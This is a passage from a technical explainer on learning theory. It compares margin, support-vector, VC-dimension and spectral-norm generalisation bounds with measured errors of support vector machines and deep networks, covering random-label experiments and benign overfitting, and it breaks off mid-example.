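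The resulting numbers were very weak. Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers*, quoted a slightly improved version for separable data. With k = 64(R/γ)², it is

true error ≤ (2/n) ( k log₂(8en/k) log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/δ) ).

For R/γ = 10 and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 23. Even when γ equals R, the largest margin possible, Herbrich and colleagues calculated that it takes 153,892 examples to bring the bound down to 0.29. The Rademacher bound reaches 0.29 with about 124 examples if γ is fixed in advance. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) also improved on the early results by a squared logarithm and reduced the constants from about 1,000 to 9 or 18.

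### Counting support vectors

Vapnik gave another guarantee that involves neither dimension nor margin. Remove one training point, train on the other n − 1, and test the result on the removed point. If the point is not a support vector, its removal leaves the hyperplane unchanged, and the hyperplane classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can therefore become errors. Each removed point is a fresh example for the machine trained without it, so averaging over all points and all training sets gives

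expected true error after n − 1 examples ≤ expected number of support vectors / n.

So a problem that typically produces 500 support vectors from 10,000 examples has an expected error of at most 5%. Vapnik also proved a version of this bound for separating hyperplanes through the origin, with (R/γ)² in place of the number of support vectors. If R/γ = 10, the bound is 0.1 at 1,000 examples and 0.001 at 100,000. These figures are much lower than those in the table, but they bound the average error over training sets and don't guarantee a low error for the one machine an engineer has built.

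Turning them into statements that hold with high probability took until 2020. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) used the fact that k support vectors determine the whole classifier. Divide the sample into 2k blocks. The support vectors lie in at most k of them, so training on some choice of k blocks would have produced the same hyperplane, and the remaining blocks, about half the data, act as a test set. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose the k blocks, and a union bound over them adds only k ln 4. With separable data and a limit k on the number of support vectors set in advance, this gives

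true error ≤ (2/(n − 2k)) (k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) extended this to the number of support vectors observed after training, k, by replacing 1/δ with (k + 1)(k + 2)/δ. With 500 support vectors among 10,000 examples, the limit on the true error is about 16%, compared with 5% for the average.

They also derived a margin bound for separable data, (4/n)(6(R/γ)² + ln(e/δ)). When R/γ = 10, the bound is 2.4 for 1,000 examples, which is useless, and 0.024 for 100,000, which is almost three times tighter than the Rademacher bound. Up to constants, no method can have a better guarantee in terms of the margin alone. The perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that corrects its mistakes until none are left, has a guarantee of the same form. It doesn't look for the widest margin, yet the γ in its bound is the widest margin that any hyperplane could achieve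 on the data. This suggests that whether the data allow a wide margin matters more than whether the algorithm finds it.

Herbrich and colleagues had earlier derived an error bound that combines the margin with the number of training points that determine the classifier. In an artificial problem with 50 measurements and 100 training examples, the bound was 0.29 when the two classes were well separated. It rose to 1 when they overlapped more, although the measured error was only 7%. The bound covers only new inputs that fall outside the margin, so it suits a system that can decline to answer near the boundary.

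### How tight the bounds are

Researchers have now almost completely settled how the guarantee depends on the margin. Let q be the share of training examples with margin below γ, and let c stand for a constant that does not depend on the problem and may differ between formulas. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every hyperplane and every margin,

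true error ≤ q + c(A + √(qA)), where A = ((R/γ)² ln n + ln(1/δ))/n.

The proof shows that a wide margin limits capacity because the classifier still works after we randomly project the data onto a few dimensions and round its weights to a coarse grid. The projection needs roughly (R/γ)² ln n dimensions, however many features the data originally had, and the number of grid points is exponential in the number of dimensions. The finite-class bound then applies, and specifying a classifier takes on the order of (R/γ)² ln n bits.

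Grønlund and colleagues also constructed distributions on which some hyperplane has a true error of at least

q + c( (R/γ)² ln n / n + √(q ln(1/q) (R/γ)² / n) ).

For separable data, where q = 0, this matches their upper bound, so the ln n factor is unavoidable. Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound lacks this factor because it covers only the hyperplane that the algorithm returns, while the upper bound here has to hold for every hyperplane with the same margin.

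For data that are not quite separable, a small discrepancy remained. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, removed it with the bound

true error ≤ q + c( √( q((R/γ)² ln(e/q) + ln(e/δ)) / n ) + ((R/γ)² ln(en γ²/R²) + ln(e/δ)) / n ),

which holds for all margins between R/√n and R. It replaces ln n under the square root by ln(e/q). With 100,000 examples and 5% of them below the margin, that shrinks the term by a factor of about 1.7. Later that year, Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proved a similarly tight result for classifiers that take a weighted vote among simpler ones.

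"Tight" here means that the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate. The 2025 theorem doesn't specify c, so an engineer can't use it to calculate an error rate from a sample. The older Rademacher bound and the explicit bound for separable data are more useful for that.

### What users relied on

The theory influenced the design of support vector machines more than it influenced estimates of their error. Minimising the margin bound means keeping ‖w‖ small while allowing few margin errors, which is essentially what a soft-margin machine does. But the case for using the machines was experimental. Cortes and Vapnik compared their machine with other learning algorithms in a benchmark study of character recognition. Burges surveyed applications from face detection to text categorisation and reported that the machines' test error was usually as low as or lower than that of competing methods.

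Burges also compared the bounds with measured errors. He trained Gaussian machines on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, tested them on 60,000 more, and used (R/γ)² to estimate the VC dimension in the VC bound. The bound was about 100 times higher than the test error. But in one experiment both were lowest at the same kernel width, and for the digits 2 to 9 the values of σ² that minimised them were within a factor of two of each other. The support-vector bound was tighter, but it had no minimum over the range he tried, so it didn't help in choosing the width.

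In ordinary use, people chose the kernel width and the penalty λ by cross-validation. They divided the training data into perhaps five or ten parts, trained on all but one, measured the error on the part left out, and repeated this for each part. They kept the settings with the lowest average error, then estimated the final error on a held-out test set that had played no role in training or selection. Hoeffding's inequality alone implies that, for one machine chosen without looking at Burges's 60,000 test images, the true error would be at most half a percentage point above the error measured on those images, with 95% confidence.

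## What does VC theory say about a network that can memorise random labels?

A neural network with a fixed number of weights has a finite VC dimension, so the original VC bound, which does not use margins, applies to it. But the bound is useless for networks of ordinary size, and an experiment published in 2016 showed that a sharper estimate of the VC dimension would not change that.

### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

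A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. W is the number of weights, including the constants, and L is the number of layers.

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most of order W L log W. They also showed that, for any W sufficiently larger than L, some ReLU network of that size has a VC dimension of at least order W L log(W/L). The upper bound therefore can't be improved much in general, although the VC dimension of a particular network may be well below it.

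One construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. Each input names one weight and one digit position. The first layer selects the weight, and the later layers remove its digits a few at a time until they reach the one at that position, which the network outputs. We can produce any labelling of these inputs by changing the digits, so the network shatters them. A deeper network can read more digits from each weight, so its VC dimension can exceed the number of weights.

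The upper limit on VC dimension also has explicit constants. For a network with 2,352 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 units and about 1.7 million weights, the limit is about 116 million. Counting bits gives a tighter limit. If each of the W weights takes 32 bits, the network can compute at most 2^(32W) functions. Shattering h points takes 2^h functions, so the VC dimension is at most 56 million. With this limit, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would require more than 200 billion examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images.

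With so few images, the VC bound is vacuous. Its proof uses the growth function, which is the largest number of ways the network can label 2n points (100,000 here). If the network can shatter that many points, the growth function takes its maximum value, 2^(2n), and a higher VC dimension doesn't change it. Vapnik's version of the bound then allows a gap of √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, between training and test error, but two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

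However, these figures are based on upper bounds on VC dimension. A real network's VC dimension might be far smaller, or training might reach only a small, simple subset of the functions the network can represent.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks can memorise random labels by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. They left the images, networks and training settings unchanged. The labels no longer depended on the images, so no method's expected accuracy on new images could exceed 10%.

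They used small versions of two well-known image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. They trained all of them by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each reducing the loss on a few examples. The results were as follows, in per cent:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularised | Test accuracy, true labels, unregularised | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
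|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The unregularised Inception network fitted the training data perfectly with either the true labels or random ones. Random labels slowed training by only a small factor. The number of weights was also a poor guide to test accuracy, since the largest network got almost half of the test images wrong.

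Training error also fell to zero when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image differently, and when they replaced the images with pure noise. When they randomised only a share of the labels, training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. The network was therefore learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the rest.

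On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

Regularisation techniques discourage a learning method from fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues tried three. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. The regularised CIFAR-10 figures above use weight decay, plus random cropping for Inception and AlexNet. On ImageNet, removing all three techniques lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far better than chance. With weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, however, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that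 regularisation often helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

### What the experiments rule out

Fitting one random labelling is strong evidence that a network has a large VC dimension, though it doesn't prove that the network shatters the images. If we merge the ten classes into two groups of five, the Inception network has fitted 50,000 random two-way labels. If this two-way classifier had a VC dimension below 24,800, then by the Sauer-Shelah lemma it could produce fewer than 5% of all possible labellings, and it would probably have failed to fit a random one. At a VC dimension of 24,800, the bound already allows a gap of 1.09. The same calculation works if the class contains only the networks that training can reach, so a smaller "effective" class does not help.

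A more general argument, which does not use the VC dimension, applies to any bound on the gap that depends only on the model class, the training method, n and δ. Such a bound must also hold for randomly labelled images, because they too are i.i.d. draws from a distribution. The measured gap for random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least about 0.9. The bound is the same for the true labels, where the measured gap was only 14 points.

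This rules out any explanation that rests only on the hypothesis class and on properties of the algorithm that do not depend on the data. Uniform stability is one such property. It measures the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any input, over all data sets. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, it does not depend on the labels.

Bounds that depend on the data or on the learned function remain possible. The margin bound is one, since a classifier may separate real data by a wide margin and randomly labelled data by only a narrow one. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, derived another for two-layer networks with weights between −1 and 1. It depends on the width such a network needs to classify the whole distribution correctly with some confidence. If the sample and the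 network are both large enough relative to that width, every network that minimises the training loss has high accuracy, and making the network wider only improves the guarantee. But the required width is unknown for a real task and the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so an engineer can't calculate an error rate from it.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make a different objection to gap bounds in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If 10% of labels are unpredictable noise, a classifier that fits its training data exactly has a gap of at least 10 points between training and test error, however much data it is trained on. They call such bounds vacuous, which seems too strong, because a guarantee of at most 12% error would be very good if 10% were unavoidable.

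### A linear model that fits noise and predicts well

A linear model can fit noise exactly and still predict well. Suppose the quantity to predict is y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. The learner receives 100 examples. Each contains x and some junk measurements, which are independent of x and y and have equal variances that sum to 1. All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero.

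The learner fits a linear function by least squares. With more than 100 measurements, infinitely many linear functions fit the 100 examples exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent finds this solution if it starts from zero and reaches an exact fit. Even a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of 1 because of the noise. On average, the learner's error exceeds that by about these amounts:

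| Measurements used | Exact fit to the training data? | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predict zero) | No | 1.00 |
| 1 (x alone) | No | 0.01 |
| 10 | No | 0.11 |
| 50 | No | 1.02 |
| 90 | No | 10 |
| 110 | Yes | 11 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises to a peak near the point where an exact fit first becomes possible, and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named this pattern double descent. Wilson traces it back to at least 1989.

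Near the peak, the learner has barely enough measurements to fit the noise and needs large weights on the junk to do so. With 10,000 measurements, the junk values of any two examples, viewed as vectors, are nearly perpendicular, so the learner can correct each training example separately with small weights. A new example's junk vector is also nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples, so these corrections hardly affect its prediction. The fitted function is thus a simple part that predicts y from x, plus a spiky part that matters only at the training points. This is called benign overfitting, though Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term benign interpolation.

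The effect depends on the data as well as the method. If each junk measurement had variance 1, the learner with 10,000 measurements would give x a weight of only about 0.01 and do no better than always predicting zero. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gave general conditions for the effect, which require many low-variance directions relative to the number of examples. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) showed that even with suitable inputs, the effect generally disappears if the true relationship is not linear. Theory is much less complete outside linear regression, according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025).

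A model that fits real images exactly can also generalise without being a neural network. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error, although the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that a small norm doesn't predict good generalisation. This comparison is hard to interpret because the margin bound depends on the norm multiplied by the length of the feature vectors, and preprocessing can change both.

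### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson argues that none of this behaviour is unique to deep learning. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty on its squared coefficients that doubles with each higher power. It fits a smooth curve mainly with low powers and predicts reasonably well, but it can also pass exactly through pure noise. The method has what he calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some functions to others but excludes almost none.

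A bound can take such a preference into account. Structural risk minimisation does this by dividing δ among the classes in a series, and the same argument works for single functions. If each function h has a weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data, and the weights sum to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

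The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. A natural choice is to give each function a weight of 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits needed to describe it. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowed gap is then 0.10 for a function of 1,440 bits, 0.26 for 10,000 bits and 0.50 for 36,000 bits.

This bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. There are 10^50,000 equally likely ways to label the CIFAR-10 images at random, and the weights under P sum to at most 1. So whatever P we choose in advance, a function that fits the random labels will almost certainly have a weight of around 10^(−50,000) or less. The bound on the gap is then at least about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. For true labels the bound can be small, but only if the trained network has a very short description. For the Inception network, 1,440 bits is less than a thousandth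 of a bit per parameter. Wilson cites a compression bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, so some networks have descriptions short enough to be useful.

Lawrence Chan (2026), in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, gives Zhang and colleagues' experiments more weight. He argues that they ended the hope that deep learning could be explained by the simplicity of the class of trainable networks, though he admits that "killed" in his title is an exaggeration. When a reader asked what results would have supported VC theory, Chan answered that the networks might have failed to fit random labels, or needed perhaps 100 times more training steps. He puts the actual slowdown at 1.5 to 3.5 times.

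Chan also writes that, if the VC results were roughly tight, a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless on new data. This doesn't follow, because a large VC dimension removes a guarantee but doesn't predict failure. Another commenter objected that a standard textbook from 2014 already contained bounds that assign weights to functions or classes. A theorist could therefore have read the experiments as a sign that training tends to find certain functions, and looked for the right way to measure that tendency. This is close to Wilson's view, and it is logically correct. In a sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan agrees that the experiments did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network, but he complains that the bounds researchers later built from weight norms and margins also failed.

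Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that Wilson's bounds explain why networks generalise. The bounds are small only when the functions that fit the data are simple according to P, and nothing in the theorem implies that this holds for real data. Which functions count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them. Wilson had already noted in 2025 that translating between programming languages typically adds only kilobytes to a description, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. But for CIFAR-10, one extra kilobyte would raise an allowed gap from 0.10 to 0.26.

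This dispute matters more for explanation than for safety. The inequality holds for any P fixed in advance, whether or not the world is simple. If P is a poor choice, the bound will be large, and the engineer can see that.

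## Can margin bounds be carried over to deep networks?

The random-label experiments do not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, and the margin bound for support vector machines is a natural template for such a bound. But a margin is harder to define for a network than for a hyperplane.

### Normalising the score gap

A network that sorts inputs into several classes computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles all the margins without changing any prediction. In a ten-layer ReLU network with no added constants, doubling the weights in every layer multiplies the margins by 1,024. If a bound depended only on the raw margin, we could make it as small as we liked by rescaling the weights. *Explaining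 generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this argument to show that such a bound cannot be valid.

Linear classifiers have the same problem, and dividing the score by ‖w‖ solves it. For networks, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) divides the margin by a quantity built from the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the distance between two outputs of the network is at most the distance between their inputs times the product of the spectral norms. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margin and this product, so their ratio stays the same.

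### The spectrally normalised bound

For a network with L layers, let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i. Let dᵢ be the distance of that layer from a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero or the random initial weights. To calculate dᵢ, take the difference between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values, find its length, and add up these lengths over the layer. Let B be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, m the largest number of inputs or units in any layer, and q the share of training examples with margin at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every γ > 0,

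true error ≤ q + c( (B/(γ√n)) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · D · ln m + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ), where D = ( Σ (dᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here c stands for constants and other logarithmic factors that the theorem does not specify. With one layer, one output and a reference of zero, the product is ‖w‖ and D is 1. The main term is then B‖w‖/(γ√n), apart from the factors c and ln m. This has the same form as the bound for support vector machines, because γ/‖w‖ is the geometric margin.

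The proof replaces each layer's weights with a nearby choice from a finite list, then counts the combinations. Each later layer can magnify the resulting error by up to its spectral norm. The choices in each list must therefore be close enough together to keep the error small after this magnification, which is why the product of the spectral norms appears in the bound.

This product grows very quickly with depth:

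| Spectral norm of each layer | Product, 10 layers | Product, 50 layers | Extra data needed to offset 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 7 times |
| 1.5 | 58 | 640 million | 3,300 times |
| 2 | 1,024 | 10^15 | 1 million times |

The figures in the last column are for a fixed margin γ. Margins usually grow with the weights, but they may grow more slowly than the product, which measures the network's total stretch only if every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles vertical distances and halves horizontal ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave distances unchanged but contribute a factor of 4 to the bound, and ten such alternating layers contribute a factor of 1,024.

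The bound can still be vacuous when every spectral norm is 1. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, pointed out that B times the product of the spectral norms, divided by γ, can't be much below 1, because the scores would be too small for any example to have a margin of γ. Suppose this ratio is 1 for a network of ten layers, each with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. If the weights look like independent random numbers and the reference is zero, D is about 8,100. With 50,000 examples, the main term is then about 226 before multiplying by c. If the reference is instead the initial weights, and training moves each unit's weights by 1% of their length, the term falls to 2.3. The bound is still vacuous unless c is well below one half.

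Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound with a different method, PAC-Bayes. They asked how much random noise can be added to the weights before some score changes by more than γ/4. A network that tolerates more noise needs less precise weights, so describing them adds less to the bound. The tolerance shrinks as the product of spectral norms grows, so the same product appears in their bound. The final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is at least as good, apart from logarithmic factors, and Neyshabur and colleagues accepted that it was better than theirs.

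They also compared their bound with the VC bound. Even when the product and the margin cancel out, their bound is smaller only if the sum of a layer's squared weights, divided by its squared spectral norm, is well below the network's width divided by its depth. For the ten-layer network above, width divided by depth is 51, while random weights give a ratio of about 128, so their bound can be worse than the VC bound even though it was designed to avoid counting parameters.

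A better proof can't remove the product of spectral norms altogether if it limits nothing else about the network. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the Rademacher complexity of the scores, or how well they can match random signs, grows at least in proportion to this product. But Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, argue that lower bounds of this kind reflect the size of the scores more than the richness of the class. These lower bounds do not cover cases where the spectral norms are moderate or the loss has an upper limit, as error counts always do, so they leave room for better bounds.

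Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare margins rather than to report an error rate. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after normalisation the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were much larger for the easy MNIST digits than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the test error was large. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margin removed this growth. Normalised margins therefore reflect how hard a task is, although later work found that bounds of this type can increase as the training set grows.

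### Does gradient descent find large margins?

A network gets a good margin bound only if training finds weights with a large normalised margin. Bartlett and colleagues noted in 2017 that their analysis did not prove that stochastic gradient descent finds such weights. Two later results gave some reason to think it does.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues (2018) studied gradient descent on a linear classifier with the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−z)) for an example with margin z. If the data are separable, making the weight vector w longer can always reduce this loss, so w grows without limit. The loss on each example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all the remaining loss and determine the direction in which w grows. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to that of the support vector machine,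 although the algorithm does not explicitly maximise a margin. The difference between the two directions shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the difference reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2020) extended this idea to networks in which multiplying all the weights by any a > 0 multiplies the scores by a^L, such as ReLU networks without added constants. They divided the smallest training margin by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent with small steps increases a smoothed version of this ratio. The weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, though the ratio there may not be the largest possible. The trained network thus resembles a support vector machine, with ‖θ‖^L in place of ‖w‖. The product of spectral norms is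 at most (‖θ‖/√L)^L, so a margin that is large by Lyu and Li's measure is also large relative to that product.

These results don't guarantee a large margin in absolute terms. They also apply to random labels, for which even the largest possible margin may be tiny. To get an error bound, we need to either measure the margin after training or assume something about the data.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made such an assumption in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. Near its initial weights, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose features are the derivatives of the network's score with respect to the weights. They assume that this linear classifier separates the data with margin γ. Gradient descent then reaches an expected loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), which matches the best rate for support vector machines except for the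 factor L⁶. For L = 3 layers, γ = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000 examples, this is about 0.07, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the theorem also requires a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, which in this example is about 4 × 10^15 units per layer, far more than any realistic network has.

### Ranking networks and certifying one

A vacuous bound could still help to choose between networks, much as Burges's bound was lowest near the right kernel width despite being far too large. Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this by training over 10,000 networks and evaluating more than 40 measures, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) recounts. They varied choices such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate, then checked whether each measure ranked the networks in order of their generalisation gaps.

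*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports a limited correlation between products of spectral norms and the generalisation gap, and stronger correlations for sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. By contrast, *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) counts margin-based measures among the strongest predictors of generalisation. These findings may all be right, because a measure can use margins without dividing by the product of spectral norms.

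Jiang and colleagues then organised a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. Each entrant submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. The organisers ran the programs on image networks that the entrants had not seen and scored how well the numbers predicted which networks would generalise better. The winning method, by Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, measures how tightly a network clusters examples of the same class internally and how well it classifies blends of training images, but it does not give an error bound.

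Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that average correlations can hide failures. A measure may rank networks correctly when only the width varies but in reverse order when only the depth varies. They therefore judged each measure by its worst performance over many such settings, and found none reliable in all of them.

Even a measure that ranked every network correctly would not certify any of them. For example, values of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 would correctly rank three networks with gaps of 5%, 10% and 15%, but would not limit the error of any of them. A valid bound can also be useless for ranking, since "the error is at most 100%" holds for every network. An engineer could use networks with known test errors to convert a measure into an estimated error rate for a new network. But the estimate would rely on the new network resembling the others, which the margin theorems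 do not guarantee.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to reduce the product of spectral norms or replace it with something smaller. One approach uses the observation that training often produces weight matrices of approximately low rank, meaning that their outputs vary in only a few independent directions. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) derives bounds that measure each layer by both its rank and its norms, with an adjustable exponent p setting the balance. The bound for fully connected networks raises the product of spectral norms to the power p/(p + 2). With p = 0.5, a product of 1,024 contributes only a factor of 4, though other terms grow. As p approaches zero, the product disappears and the number of examples needed grows as width × rank × depth².

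For ten layers of width 512 and rank 10, a non-vacuous bound would require about 512,000 training examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 26 million if we count every weight. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the bound would still be vacuous for a network of this size.

Nong and Ledent do something similar for networks in which most weights are close to zero. They split each weight matrix into a few large weights and many small ones, and their bound depends on the number of large weights and the size of the small ones. If the small weights are exactly zero, the bound on the gap is of order √(L × number of non-zero weights / n). With ten layers and 50,000 examples, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, this is below 1 only for networks with fewer than 5,000 non-zero weights, and a bound of 0.1 would require a network with only 50. The AlexNet in the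 random-label experiments had about 1.4 million weights, so it would need to be extremely sparse to benefit.

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) covers transformers, the type of network used in large language models. If the ranks and spectral norms of the layers are limited, its bounds remove the factor that grows exponentially with depth and reduce the remaining dependence on depth from L^1.5 to √L. For 24 layers, the remaining factor falls from 118 to about 5. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound for fully connected networks that can be exponentially tighter than one based on products of norms. These improvements are relative to other upper bounds, and a bound of 10^15 made a million times smaller is still a billion, so they don't show that either new bound is small.

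One bound comes close to measured errors, but computing it requires the test labels. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, consider ReLU networks with no more training examples than input dimensions, which means at most 784 examples for MNIST. They construct weights that fit the training data exactly and have a bound that doesn't depend on depth or width. In experiments on MNIST with small networks, their bounds agreed with the true test error to within 22% on average. But the calculation matches each test example to the nearest training example and uses the test labels as well as the images, so anyone who can compute the bound can also measure the error directly. The inequality doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption, but it applies only to the test set used in the calculation and doesn't certify performance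 on future inputs.

The most encouraging numbers are for networks with a single hidden layer. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) measure how far training moves each hidden unit's incoming weights, multiply this distance by the size of the unit's outgoing weight, and add up the results. A very wide network can fit the data while most units' incoming weights hardly move, so this sum may stay small as the width grows. If the incoming weights of only one of 2^18 units move and all the outgoing weights are equal, the sum is 512 times smaller than the corresponding product of ordinary norms.

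Lei and Xie trained networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The largest MNIST network had about 268 million weights and 13,007 training examples. With all its constants included, their bound on the generalisation gap was below 1 at every width tested, while each of the older bounds they calculated exceeded 1 in at least some settings. They call any value below 1 non-vacuous. But to bound the test error, this value must be added to a training loss that penalises small margins as well as mistakes, and only a total below 0.5 guarantees that the network is better than a coin toss.

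## Are the bounds merely loose, or does the method itself fail?

If a bound is merely loose, more data or a sharper proof should tighten it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that more data can make the spectral-norm bounds worse. They also argued that sharper proofs of the same kind may not help, because the problem is uniform convergence itself, the method behind nearly all these bounds.

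### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on different numbers of MNIST digits. They updated the weights after every single example and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a score margin of at least 10. The margin in the bounds was therefore the same for every sample size n, and only n and the weights could change the result. They found these approximate power laws:

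| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | Falls to 37% of its value |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | At least n^0.4 | At least 2.5 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | About n | 10 times larger |
| Spectral-norm bounds on the gap | At least n^0.68 | At least 4.8 times larger |

The bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur and colleagues both divide by √n, but the measured norms in their numerators grew faster than √n, so the bounds increased with n. The VC bound is enormous, but for a fixed network it at least shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

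Measuring distances from a better reference point than the initial weights did not look promising, because two networks that started from the same weights and trained on separate samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The bounds still grew with n when they used a larger margin. They grew less when each update used a larger batch of examples, so the growth depends partly on how the network is trained.

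### A good classifier that fails on a mirrored sample

To show that uniform convergence itself can fail, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, and each input has one signal coordinate and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal coordinate is 2y/√n, so its sign always matches the label. The noise coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label.

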